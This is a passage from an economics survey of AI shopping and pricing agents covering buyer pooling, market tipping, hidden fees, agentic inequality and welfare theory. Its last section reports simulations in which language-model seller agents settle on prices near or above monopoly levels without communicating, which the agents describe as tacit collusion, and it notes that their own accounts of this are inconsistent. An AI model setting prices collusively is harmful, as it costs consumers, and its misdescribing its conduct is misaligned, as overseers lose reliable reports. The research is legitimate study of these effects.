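Bargaining power also depends on each side's outside option, which is the best it can do without a deal. Inderst explains in *The Economics of Buyer Power*, a talk for competition officials, that the two sides bargain over the gains that remain after subtracting the value of both outside options. A large buyer can often turn to another supplier at a lower cost per unit. Suppose a rival product would leave each buyer $30 better off, but finding and checking it costs $50,000 however many people buy it. This option is worthless to a lone buyer, but an agent with 2,500 users can spread the cost to $20 each, which leaves each user an outside option worth $10. Splitting the other $30 of gains equally gives each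 user another $15, for a total gain of $25 and a price of $75.

The table shows the price per user for agents of different sizes.

| | 1 buyer | 2,500 buyers | 5,000 buyers | 10,000 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant cost | $80 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Rising cost | $90 | $87.50 | $85 | $80 |
| Falling cost | $70 | $72.50 | $75 | $80 |
| Constant cost, substitute available | $80 | $75 | $70 | $67.50 |

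An agent can credibly threaten to switch to a substitute only if its users would accept one. It has a lot of leverage over a running shoe brand when a user wants any decent shoe under $90, but none when the user insists on that brand. Its bargaining power may therefore depend more on how much freedom users allow in their mandates than on how many users it has.

Evidence from drug prices supports this. Ellison and Snyder (2010), in *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals*, compared what large chains and independent drugstores in the United States paid for antibiotics in the early 1990s. The chains got no discount on patented drugs, which drugstores cannot replace once a doctor has prescribed them, and at most 2 percent on drugs with expired patents. Hospitals got much better prices than drugstores because they can restrict which drugs their doctors prescribe. Ellison and Snyder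 also report that a British grocery inquiry found that large buyers got discounts on store-brand goods, which a supermarket can order from several suppliers, but not on suppliers' own brands.

Size has been a greater advantage in television. Doudchenko and Yurukoglu (2016), in *Size Effects and Bargaining Power in the Multichannel Television Industry*, estimate that large distributors such as Comcast pay about 25 percent less for content than smaller ones. The benefit of pooling varies by industry, so a provider's total number of users is a poor guide to its power over any particular seller.

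### Whether the market tips

In the rising-cost example, an agent with a quarter of the buyers gets a price of $87.50 and one with half gets $85. Users of the smaller agent save $2.50 per purchase by switching, and each switch lowers the larger agent's price slightly. This is the feedback loop that Agranat and Gal describe. It doesn't occur if costs are constant and size brings no other advantage. With falling costs, the smaller agent gets the better price, so users have a reason to switch to it instead.

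Even where size helps, several things could keep the market from tipping toward a single agent. Users can have several agents and send each purchase to whichever has the best terms, so a new provider might begin with one product, such as hotel rooms, and build a large share there. Small agents could also combine their users' purchases. Finally, the large agent may lose its advantage by charging too much. It can add a commission of almost $2.50 to each purchase before its users would do better with the smaller agent, but a commission that high would give new users little reason to choose it.

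The market is more likely to tip if people use one agent for everything, and many might, because an agent that knows their calendar, payment details and tastes is convenient. Providers that already control phones or browsers have a further advantage. Bostoen and Krämer (2024) observe in *AI Agents and Ecosystems Contestability* that the power to steer demand moves to the agent, which could weaken today's digital gatekeepers, but that the same gatekeepers may run many of the agents. If they do, defaults and device access might determine which agents grow, and pooled bargaining power could then entrench the winners.

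### Countervailing power

Pooling is not necessarily harmful. In 1952, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that large buyers can limit the power of large suppliers, which he called countervailing power. *Algorithmic Consumers* (Gal and Elkin-Koren, 2017) applies the idea to software that shops for people. Such software can form buying groups far more easily than people can. It can recognise a cartel and refuse to buy until prices fall, or direct some purchases to new sellers to encourage them to enter the market.

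A buying group can also protect its members' anonymity. A bookseller might charge a law professor more than a student for the same book, but it can't do so if one agent buys for both and reveals nothing about either. If the bookseller then sets a low price for everyone, the professor gains and the student loses nothing, but it might instead set a single price that the student can't afford. Gal and Elkin-Koren accept that anonymity would deprive some people of lower prices or useful personalised offers.

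Lower prices do not necessarily increase the total gains from trade. When an agent for all 10,000 buyers cuts the price from $90 to $80 in the rising-cost example, buyers gain $100,000 and the seller loses the same amount, while making and selling just as many units as before. In Loertscher and Marx's *Countervailing Power* (2019), mergers never increase total surplus if bargaining strengths stay fixed, but they can if they make the two sides' strengths more equal. A buyers' agent is easier to justify when it faces a dominant seller than when it faces many small ones.

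### Who keeps the discount

Users may not get the full discount, because the provider can keep part of it. Gal and Elkin-Koren warn that a provider may also demand price parity, a promise that the seller will not charge anyone else less. Users then cannot find a better deal elsewhere, and the provider has less reason to improve its service.

Pharmacy benefit managers, which negotiate drug rebates for many American health insurers at once, are the closest existing parallel. Che (2025), in *Do Middlemen Raise Drug Costs?*, explains how their incentives can go wrong, so that a manager wins a bigger rebate but the patient pays more. Suppose a drug has a list price of $100, the patient pays 10 percent of that and the manager wins a $60 rebate for the insurer. The patient pays $10, the insurer pays $30 and the drugmaker receives $40. If the list price doubles to $200 and the rebate rises to $160,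 the drugmaker still receives $40 and the insurer's cost falls to $20, but the patient's payment rises to $20.

Che modelled the market for pharmacy benefit managers, which negotiate drug rebates for insurers, using data on blood thinners under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for the elderly. In the model, removing the managers would hardly change overall list prices or rebates, because the largest insurers could negotiate similar rebates themselves, but small insurers would do worse. Requiring insurers to pass rebates on at the pharmacy counter would lower patients' prices by about 25 percent on average and raise consumption by 8 percent. This is good evidence that pooling can help small buyers and that the benefit depends heavily on how the intermediary earns its money. An AI agent provider would have less reason to favour large headline discounts over low final prices if it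 charged a flat subscription fee instead of a commission.

### Squeezed sellers and other buyers

An agent can also lower prices by withholding demand, which Inderst distinguishes from bargaining. Suppose the rising costs belong to many small sellers, from $40 for the most efficient to $80 for the least, and one market price applies to all. Supplying all 10,000 buyers requires a price of $80. If the agent buys only 7,500 units, the price drops to $70 and buyers' total surplus rises from $200,000 to $225,000. Sellers lose $87,500, so the combined surplus of buyers and sellers falls by $62,500. A quarter of the users go without the good. An agent that served each user faithfully would not do this unless the users who bought the good compensated those who missed out.

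Bargaining wastes less but can still hurt third parties. A discount for one powerful buyer may worsen the terms for weaker ones, which economists call a waterbed effect. Inderst considers it more likely when the other buyers are already weak. Where rivals are equally strong, the discount may spread to them instead. The rising-cost example has no waterbed effect because people outside the agent's group still pay $90.

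Sellers may also invest less if they expect a powerful agent to claim the proceeds. Inderst and Wey (2005) challenge this view in *How Strong Buyers Spur Upstream Innovation*. In their model, the deal a large buyer gets depends only on its alternative supplier, so the seller keeps every dollar it saves by cutting costs, instead of the half it would keep under an equal split. The result may not carry over to better products, and a small seller that goes bankrupt cannot invest at all. Inderst presumes that buyers' bargaining power benefits consumers, at least in the short run, and that theories of harm need solid evidence. That seems reasonable for agents too, provided that users receive the discount.

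### One agent for many sellers

When sellers delegate to one agent, the same pooling works against buyers. The agent can align its users' prices or refuse to let any of them sell to a particular buyer. The table illustrates the scale of the effect in the four-seller pricing game. It assumes that one provider sets its users' prices to maximise their joint profit, the remaining sellers respond independently and nobody pays fees.

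| Sellers using the provider | Users' price | Users' profit each | Other sellers' price | Other sellers' profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1.33 | 0.081 | 1.33 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 0.088 | 1.35 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 0.112 | 1.41 | 0.159 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 0.201 | – | – |

Sellers outside the group earn more than those inside it, because they undercut the group's high price. Each seller still gains by joining, and the gain grows with the group, from about 0.007 per round for the second seller to 0.014 for the third and 0.042 for the fourth. Tipping is therefore a stronger prediction here than among buyers' agents. It requires only a provider that maximises the sellers' joint profit, with no threats, rising costs or communication between the sellers.

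The economist Joseph Harrington has written several papers on whether a provider would do that. *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (2022) models a profit-maximising developer that sells software to competing firms, each of which decides whether to adopt it. The software lets firms adjust prices to changes in demand. In the model, it does not weaken competition, but it makes prices more sensitive to demand, which raises industry profit and makes consumers worse off.

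For example, suppose a hotel has 100 guests on busy nights and 50 on quiet ones, with equal numbers of each kind of night, and always charges $100. If it switches to $110 on busy nights and $90 on quiet ones, and the number of guests stays the same, its average posted price is still $100, but the average guest pays $103.33 because most guests come on busy nights.

Harrington argues in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* that the provider may have an incentive to recommend supracompetitive prices even without the firms' support or knowledge. For example, a provider that earns a share of its users' revenue would have an obvious motive. In *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal (2026) also find theoretical support for scrutinising common pricing software that uses competitors' data.

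Harrington (2025), in *An economic test for an unlawful agreement*, proposes a way to tell coordinated adoption from independent adoption. The average price among adopters rises with the number of adopters if firms agreed to adopt the software, but not if each firm decided alone. The table shows the collusive pattern, with users' prices rising from 1.43 to 1.59 and then 2.05, even though the sellers never agreed on anything. A provider that raised prices on its own could produce the same pattern, so blaming the sellers would require evidence beyond this test.

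Harrington also raises an objection to restricting such providers. Unlike ordinary price fixing, pricing software can benefit buyers by finding prices that fit market conditions better, for instance by filling hotel rooms that would otherwise stay empty. Agranat and Gal summarise the objection as being that it is problematic to condemn an agent's growth when many users have chosen it because it serves them well. They reply that regulators could restrict pooling alone if the benefits do not depend on it, but that separating pooling from the benefits in the code may be hard. If they cannot be separated, regulators would have to either allow pooling or ban the agents.

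For sellers' agents, the choice may be less stark. A provider could forecast demand for all its users and still set each user's price as if it did not serve the others. In the pricing game, that would bring the price back to 1.33 even if all four sellers used the same software. Checking that a provider prices this way is harder when the agent is a language model, because its objective may not appear in its code.

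## Theory of efficiency and fairness in agent-mediated markets

Agents can change the gains from trade and who gets them, even if no provider uses its size to bargain and sellers don't coordinate. The most optimistic theory starts with the cost of using a market.

### The Coasean argument

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the costs of using markets help determine how people and firms organise their business. These include the costs of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that much of this cost is human labour, which AI agents could replace very cheaply. Trades that were not worth these costs would then go ahead.

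*The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a taxpayer who hesitates to change tax preparers because she would have to explain her finances again. If a more efficient rival charges $100 less, but the explaining takes four hours that she values at $30 each, she would lose $20 by switching, so she stays. If her agent can pass on the same information for $1, she gains $99 by switching. Her old preparer can no longer rely on her staying, and may cut its price for everyone.

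Agents should help most where one side trades much more often than the other. A family might buy a home once a decade from people who sell homes every day. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent drawing on millions of transactions could give the family the bargaining power of a frequent trader. Agents can also run many negotiations at once and spot phone contracts that don't suit how a customer uses the phone.

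An agent can be worth using even if it shops slightly worse than its user, because the time it saves may make up for the worse purchase. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild adds that researchers often compare agents with a nearly all-knowing shopper instead of the people the agents would replace.

Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, and it largely failed to, which is a reason for caution about agents. Shahidi and colleagues offer several explanations. People's time became more valuable as they became more productive, so they were still reluctant to spend it searching. Agents solve this problem but not the others. Easier search can also raise prices when products differ, because buyers who find exactly what they want are less willing to switch. Sellers also made their prices harder to compare.

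Users may also not receive the gains. Rothschild and colleagues contrast an open "web of agents", in which any agent can deal with any other, with "agentic walled gardens", in which a few companies decide whom agents may deal with. A walled garden could filter out fraud and insure users against mistakes, but its owner could also charge heavily for access. The Coasean argument is therefore a better guide to how large the gains would be than to who would receive them.

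### What the welfare theorems promise

An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Under the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. Under the second theorem, any Pareto efficient outcome can arise as a competitive equilibrium if society first redistributes what people own. A government that dislikes the market's outcome could therefore redistribute wealth and leave prices alone.

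The welfare theorems assume that buyers and sellers are too small to move prices, that they bear the full costs of their choices and that they choose what they actually want. Hadfield and Koh accept that agents bring markets closer to this ideal by making transactions cheaper. But an agent works from an incomplete description of its user's wishes, so it can choose something the user does not want.

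An agent's small errors matter more when a choice has many aspects. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited population for a good match for the person they represent. If enough characteristics matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates themselves. For a similar reason, Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to be better at selling houses than buying them. A seller mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things.

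In a monoculture, where mistakes don't average out, prices also stop reflecting what people want. Suppose a town has 100 visitors a night and 100 hotel rooms, half of them with a pool. Visitors value a pool at anything from $0 to $40, spread evenly, so rooms with a pool cost $20 more. If every agent overestimates the value of a pool by $20, the extra charge rises to $40. The same visitors get the pools, but they pay $20 too much. Hotels that could add a pool for $30 per room would do so, although the visitors who don't have one value it at less than $20.

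Agents' mistakes can also help buyers. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh in which agents' distorted choices lower market prices enough to leave consumers better off overall.

Congestion breaks the assumption that people bear the full costs of their choices. Shahidi and colleagues warn that agents may flood employers with tailored job applications. Suppose an application costs the applicant 10 cents and the employer $2 to read, and the small chance of success is worth $1 to the applicant. The agent will apply, although the total cost is more than twice the benefit. The applicant wouldn't have applied when writing an application took an hour. A $2 application fee would solve the problem, but it would be hardest on people with little money. Websites face similar congestion, and the internet company Cloudflare now lets them charge agents for each visit.

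### Ever tougher agents

Users can also destroy gains by making their agents too tough. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that people can benefit from sending a negotiator whose incentives differ from their own, typically one who is less desperate for a deal. Human negotiators with exactly the right attitude are hard to find, but users may be able to give an AI agent almost any attitude. Hadfield and Koh call this a "preference selection game", in which users first choose their agents' goals and then the agents bargain.

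In the folding bike example, the two users have $60 of gains to divide. Suppose two flexible agents split the gains evenly, while a tough agent gets $45 against a flexible one, leaving $15 for the other user. Two tough agents also split evenly when they agree, but 40 percent of their negotiations fail, so each user can expect only $18. Each user does better with a tough agent whatever the other chooses, getting $45 instead of $30 against a flexible agent and an expected $18 instead of $15 against a tough one. Both users therefore choose tough agents, and their combined expected gains fall from $60 to $36.

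This race has a limit. If more than half of the negotiations between tough agents failed, a user who expected to face a tough agent would do better with a flexible one. Users who trade with each other repeatedly would also have a reason to avoid using tough agents.

### How accurate shopping can raise prices

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models three sellers, one with a high-quality product, one with a middle-quality product and one with a low-quality product. A shopping platform hosts two of them, and without AI its customers see only those two. Buyers differ in how much they will pay for quality. When they compare two products, they give too much weight to either price or quality, whichever differs more in proportion. In the model's equilibria, price always differs more, so buyers give too little weight to quality.

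AI adds the third product to those considered, in one of two ways. An assistant shows each buyer the two products that are truly best for them and lets them choose. An agent picks the best product, and the buyer only approves the purchase. Each seller knows which system buyers use and charges all buyers the same price.

Suppose the products have 180, 115 and 50 points of quality and cost nothing to make, and buyers' valuations of a point are spread evenly from $0 to $2. Buyers who choose for themselves underweight quality by half, the strongest bias Guo and colleagues consider. The platform hosts the two highest-quality products. The table shows the equilibrium under each system, with surplus and profit averaged over all potential buyers.

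| | No AI | Assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of high-quality product | $38.68 | $40.25 | $74.90 |
| Price of middle-quality product | $12.36 | $15.50 | $19.80 |
| Price of low-quality product | not shown | $3.25 | $4.30 |
| Buyers who buy nothing | 11% | 6% | 4% |
| Consumer surplus | $141.32 | $140.18 | $117.79 |
| Sellers' profit | $26.69 | $28.87 | $49.51 |

With the assistant, the middle seller faces a new rival but raises its price. To win buyers from the low-quality seller, it would have to cut its price to about $11 for everyone, including people who would pay more. It earns slightly more by leaving those buyers to the low-quality seller and charging $15.50. The high-quality seller then faces a less aggressive rival and raises its price too.

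The agent has a much larger effect because it gives quality its full weight. Buyers' bias had forced the sellers to compete hard on price. Without that bias, the high-quality seller can charge for its whole advantage, and its price nearly doubles. Total gains barely change, so the effect is almost entirely a transfer from buyers to sellers of about $23 per buyer. A platform that earns commission on sales would benefit, and Guo and colleagues find that it earns at least as much from an agent as from an assistant in the cases where they can compare the two.

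The price rise in this example comes entirely from removing the bias. If buyers already weighed price and quality correctly, the products would cost $77.36 and $24.71 without AI, and the agent would lower those prices to $74.90 and $19.80 by adding a competitor. Whether agents raise prices therefore depends on how people shop now, because buyers who put too much weight on price keep prices low for everyone.

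An assistant can also leave some buyers worse off while prices fall, which Guo and colleagues call the alignment paradox. Suppose the three products have 100, 65 and 50 points of quality, the platform hosts the best and the worst, and buyers give quality 60 percent of its proper weight. Without AI, a buyer who values a point at 90 cents pays $34.29 for the best product and gains $55.71. With the assistant, the best product costs only $22.99, and the assistant correctly ranks it first. But the buyer now also sees the middle product for $3.99 and chooses it for the lower price, because they underweight the difference in quality. The buyer gains $54.51, which is $1.20 less than without AI and about $12.50 less than the best product would have brought at its new price.

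Buyers as a group still gain from the assistant in this case. An assistant that anticipated the buyer's bias could avoid the problem by showing only the best product.

### What later buyers learn

An agent's search can affect people who shop later. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models a stream of customers who each need a firm that suits them, such as a caterer for an event. Prices are fixed. Before hiring, a customer can pay to check some requirements, such as the menu, but others, such as the taste of the food, become clear only at the event. A marketplace shares the results, and later customers use them to decide which caterers are worth checking.

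Each customer cares only about their own event, so if a good caterer has an unlucky start, customers may stop checking it and never learn that it is good. Cheaper checks make this less likely, because customers will give a caterer they doubt another chance. Lucier and colleagues prove that cheaper checks of the same requirements never make customers worse off in the long run.

More thorough checks can backfire. Suppose a successful event is worth $100, checking a caterer costs $20 and the catering itself is free. A good caterer's menu suits 99 percent of customers and a bad one's suits 1 percent, and customers initially think a caterer is equally likely to be good or bad. Even when the menu suits the customer, half of the events go wrong for reasons that customers discover only later. A failed check is strong evidence of a bad caterer, and customers wrongly abandon a good one only about 1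 percent of the time.

Now suppose agents also check in advance whether the caterer is free on the date, which rules out a third of the remaining customers. A good caterer passes only 66 percent of these checks, but 75 percent of the events that go ahead succeed. If the marketplace reports only "pass" or "fail", nobody can tell whether a check failed because of the menu or the date. After a failure on the first check, customers put the chance of passing the next one at 17 percent. Another check would bring an expected $13 and cost $20, so nobody runs one. The market now loses a good caterer at least 34 percent of the time.

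The marketplace can avoid this harm by reporting the result for each requirement. Lucier and colleagues simulated markets with 15 firms, five requirements and 5,000 customers. When agents checked all five requirements, an average of 13.3 firms stayed in use with detailed reports, compared with 6.7 with pass-or-fail reports. Customers' average gain was 21 percent higher with detailed reports. In the main simulations, however, customers gained from more thorough checks even with pass-or-fail reports, so the harm is not inevitable.

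If firms can set their own prices, thorough checks can also weaken competition. If two caterers each suit 99 percent of customers, 98 percent of customers can choose between them. If each caterer passes only 66 percent of checks, that share falls to 44 percent, and a caterer can charge more when it is likely to be the only one that qualifies. Lucier and colleagues show that this can reduce consumer surplus even if no firm disappears.

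The model assumes that customers report truthfully and that the marketplace has access to every result. Competing providers of personal agents may have little reason to share what their agents learn, which would leave each provider's users with a smaller pool of experience.

### Hidden fees and people without agents

People who shop for themselves may lose when others get agents. Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* explains how firms profit from buyers who overlook the price of an add-on, such as ink for a printer. Careful buyers benefit from the same scheme by buying the cheap printer and avoiding the expensive ink.

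Suppose a product costs $10 to supply, and sellers compete until they make no profit. Each seller can add a $6 fee that costs the seller nothing and that agents always avoid. If nobody has an agent, sellers advertise a price of $4 and everyone pays $10 including the fee. If half the buyers have agents, the fee brings in an average of $3 per customer, so the advertised price rises to $7. Buyers with agents pay $7 and the others pay $13. If 90 percent have agents, they pay $9.40 and the rest pay $15.40.

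A seller who advertised an honest price of $10 would not attract the people who pay $13, because once they learn about the fee, they do better to buy elsewhere for $7 and avoid it. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", and it explains why competition alone may not end hidden fees.

Suppose having an agent saves a buyer $6 per purchase, however many others have one, but buyers all pay $10 once everyone has an agent, just as they did when nobody had one. If the agent costs $2 per purchase, everyone ends up $2 worse off than before agents existed. A provider without competitors could charge almost $6, because a user who gave up the agent while everyone else kept theirs would pay $16.

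The result is very different if sellers must charge everyone the same price. Suppose there are two sellers, and buyers without agents choose one at random and will pay up to $16. Agents always find the cheaper seller. Each seller can either charge a high price and sell only to buyers without agents, or cut its price to also win buyers with agents. In equilibrium, both sellers vary their prices unpredictably, much as shops do with sales. The table compares average prices in the two markets.

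| Buyers with agents | Hidden fee: with agent | Hidden fee: without | Single price: with agent | Single price: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $10.00 | – | $16.00 |
| 50% | $7.00 | $13.00 | $12.70 | $13.30 |
| 90% | $9.40 | $15.40 | $10.56 | $10.98 |
| All | $10.00 | – | $10.00 | – |

When a seller charges everyone the same price, buyers with agents protect buyers without them, because the seller cannot compete for buyers with agents without cutting the price for everyone. But if the seller can add a hidden fee that careful buyers avoid, the presence of buyers with agents makes the others pay more. Fairness to people without agents therefore depends on whether sellers can treat the two groups differently. Requiring sellers to include every unavoidable charge in the advertised price would help only if the rule also covered avoidable fees like this one.

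The fee may disappear before everyone has an agent. At 90 percent adoption it brings in only 60 cents per customer, so a seller that loses more than that through complaints would drop it. Sellers could also respond by designing fees that agents miss, and researchers have begun to simulate this kind of adaptation.

### Agentic inequality

Differences between people's agents may matter as much as whether they have one. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) traces unequal power and outcomes to differences in the availability, quality and quantity of agents. Availability depends on price, regulation, language, digital skills and whether a provider offers the agent at all. Quality includes reasoning, speed, reliability, access to other systems and disposition, since an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service. Quantity matters because someone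 with many agents can pursue a task in several ways at once.

Sharp and colleagues argue that this differs from earlier digital divides because running many agents is more like directing a workforce than owning a better tool, and because agents compete directly with each other, so one user's better agent can be another user's loss. Experiments have already measured gaps in outcomes between strong and weak negotiating agents. Providers also have a commercial reason to charge more for better reasoning and for more agents.

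Having more or better agents helps a richer user in contests for scarce goods, but cheap agents are good enough for most searches. Suppose quotes for a repair range evenly from $100 to $200, and each agent collects one. The lowest quote will average $110 for a user with nine agents and $101 for a richer user with 99, a difference of only $9. If the same two users compete for scarce concert tickets and every agent has an equal chance, the richer one will get about 92 percent of the tickets on average.

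The main reply is that consumers are already at a disadvantage, because firms have lawyers, pricing teams and experienced negotiators and most of their customers don't. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. An agent could challenge an unfair charge that its user wouldn't have time to dispute. Sharp and colleagues agree that widely available agents could counter manipulative sales practices, especially if agents keep getting cheaper to run.

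Both arguments can be right. Suppose car buyers currently overpay by $1,000, and a free agent reduces this to $400 and a premium agent to $100. Every buyer is better off and the gap between buyers and dealers shrinks, but a new $300 gap opens between buyers with free agents and those with premium ones. This outcome is easier to defend than the one in the hidden-fee market, where other buyers pay for the savings of people with agents.

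The reply also depends on whether agents can reach the firms they are supposed to bargain with. Pattison and colleagues point out that platforms can block or slow down agents, often secretly, and that current American law gives them wide discretion to do so. They propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms. Even a cheap, capable independent agent will do little to narrow the gap if platforms admit only their own agents.

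## Simulations of price competition between AI sellers

Theory shows that AI agents could keep prices above the competitive level, but not how often they will. To find out, researchers have let language models run simulated sellers, usually in the pricing game with logit demand.

### The founding experiment

Most of these simulations borrow their design from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer first released in 2024. Two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4, one for each seller, set prices over 300 rounds. Each agent receives its unit cost, a price above which nobody will buy, and up to 100 rounds of history. The history lists both sellers' prices but only that agent's own sales and profit. The agents don't receive the demand formula and can't communicate with each other.

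GPT-4 keeps no memory between rounds, so each agent writes down its plans and insights and reads them before setting its next price. In a separate test where each agent was the only seller, all 12 agents with notes found the most profitable price, compared with 6 of 12 without them.

Every prompt made long-run profit the top priority, and none referred to retaliation or price wars. Fish and colleagues compared two versions that differed by a few lines. One repeated the emphasis on profit and included an instruction not to undermine profitability. The other encouraged riskier experiments and included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Over 21 runs each, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69 and sellers earned about 55 percent of the extra profit available from full collusion.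 With the profit prompt, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, and profits were close to the monopoly level.

When Fish and colleagues asked whether a seller typically sells more by pricing below a competitor, agents with either prompt answered yes every time. The agents with the profit prompt therefore had this information, and the prompt's wording seems to have changed what they paid attention to.

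To test whether the notes affect prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early round and replaced an agent's plan. A plan that warned about price wars raised the next price by about 0.04 on average, and a plan to undercut lowered it by about the same amount. The notes therefore influence prices, but warnings about price wars can explain only part of the result, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war by name.

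Prompts can also have unexpected effects. Fish and colleagues told some agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, which should make undercutting more attractive. But the average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars in their plans.

Firms will probably try several prompts and keep the most profitable one, but which one that is may depend on who tests them. Fish and colleagues found that sellers earned more when both used the profit prompt than when both used the undercutting prompt. But when each seller used a different prompt, the one with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more. A software vendor that tunes one prompt for all its customers may therefore arrive at higher prices than a firm that tunes its own prompt against existing rivals.

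### Four models in eleven markets

In October 2026, Lee extended the design to four sellers and four providers. The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Lee chose each provider's cheapest model and kept its reasoning to a minimum. All the agents had the same trimmed version of the profit prompt and saw the last 20 rounds.

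Lee tested four models in 11 markets, each with four sellers. Four markets had four copies of one model, six had two copies each of two models, and one had all four models. Lee ran each market 20 times, for 200 rounds per run. The table shows averages over the last 50 rounds. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those rounds.

| Sellers | Price | Collusion index | Consumer surplus | Settled runs (of 20) |
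|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 14 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 0.92 | 3 |
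| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 0.96 | 2 |
| All four | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 5 |
| *Competitive level* | *1.33* | *0* | *1.02* | |
| *Monopoly level* | *2.05* | *1* | *0.36* | |

Claude sellers behaved most like a cartel. Within 10 to 15 rounds, they typically agreed on a single price between 1.75 and 2.25 and stayed there. Half of the DeepSeek runs ended near the competitive price after a series of small price cuts, and the other half settled between 1.6 and 2.2. The agents described the outcome as tacit collusion in both cases, so their accounts are poor evidence of whether they colluded.

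The GPT sellers gained nothing from their high prices. In 14 of 20 runs, the price drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, where most buyers buy nothing. The sellers' notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to rivals, so prices followed whichever seller had last changed its price. Similarly, in four Gemini runs, all the sellers opened at 3.00 and kept that price. The Gemini agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each earned less than half the competitive profit.

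Buyers did worse in the GPT-only and Gemini-only markets than they would have under a monopoly. An authority that looked for unusually high profits would miss the GPT-only market, even though it had the highest average price of the eleven markets.

### Why the price leader earned least

Markets with Gemini agents usually settled at higher prices because Gemini started higher. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, and both models reacted to rivals for about 30 rounds before they almost stopped changing their prices.

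But Gemini earned the least of the three models that normally settled. In the markets it shared with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. According to the demand formula, each DeepSeek seller at these prices has 27 percent more customers than each Gemini seller and earns 0.197 per round, compared with 0.167. A Gemini seller that matched the lower price would raise its profit to 0.187.

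After round 30, Gemini agents cut their price only 22 percent of the time in the round after a rival undercut them. Lee compares this to the classic theory of price leadership, in which the leader sets a high price and loses customers to followers who charge slightly less. GPT earned less than any of the other three because its constant adjustments were badly timed.

Avoiding Gemini does not help firms if they all switch to DeepSeek. In the market the two models shared, DeepSeek sellers reached a collusion index of 0.87 and Gemini sellers reached 0.59. DeepSeek sellers reached only 0.24 among themselves, so all the sellers in the shared market would have earned less if both Gemini sellers had switched to DeepSeek. Lee did not test markets with three copies of one model, so the results don't show whether a single firm would gain by switching.

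### What the agent sees

The same model can also produce very different prices depending on how a firm deploys it. Bichler and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash in a harder setting, a winner-takes-all market where all 1,000 buyers go to the cheapest seller. Each unit costs the seller 0.10, buyers will pay up to 0.36, and competitive prices with two sellers lie between 0.10 and 0.126.

In one set-up, the agent posts a single price every round after reading a raw history of up to 100 rounds, including the rival's prices. In the other, the agent reads a summary of how each of its own prices has performed and never sees the rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it assigns a probability to each possible price, and software draws the actual prices from that distribution. Buyers kept 15 percent of the gains from trade when both sellers used the raw-history set-up and 95 percent when both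 used the summary set-up.

Bichler and colleagues tested whether the random draws explained the difference by changing one feature at a time in the two-seller logit game, with five runs for each version. Random draws make a seller's behaviour harder to read, but with raw histories, prices stayed around the monopoly level whether or not the agent chose a distribution. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history each roughly halved the distance from the competitive price. The full summary set-up cut that distance to 13 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

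The agents' notes suggest a reason. Agents that saw raw histories and rival prices discussed the rival in 96 to 99 percent of their notes, for example how to avoid a price war, while agents that saw summaries and no rival prices did so in only 3 to 6 percent. The latter mostly searched for prices that sold well, and lowered their price when a high one failed to sell.

Firms could still have good reason to use the cheaper, summary-based agents. Against four standard learning algorithms, these agents took 71 to 72 percent of the combined profit over 2,000 rounds, mainly by charging less. Buyers kept 72 to 84 percent of the gains in those markets. The raw-history agents did less well against an algorithm that used the rival's prices to calculate what each possible price would have earned. The algorithm priced one or two steps below the agent and took 71 percent of the profit.

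Prices can rise even when only one seller uses a language model and its rival follows a very simple rule. In a single run, Bichler and colleagues paired a raw-history agent with a script that raises its price one step after a sale and lowers it one step otherwise. From the third round, the agent matched the script's price exactly. Each tie gave the script some sales, so it raised its price again, and by round 21 both sellers were charging the maximum.

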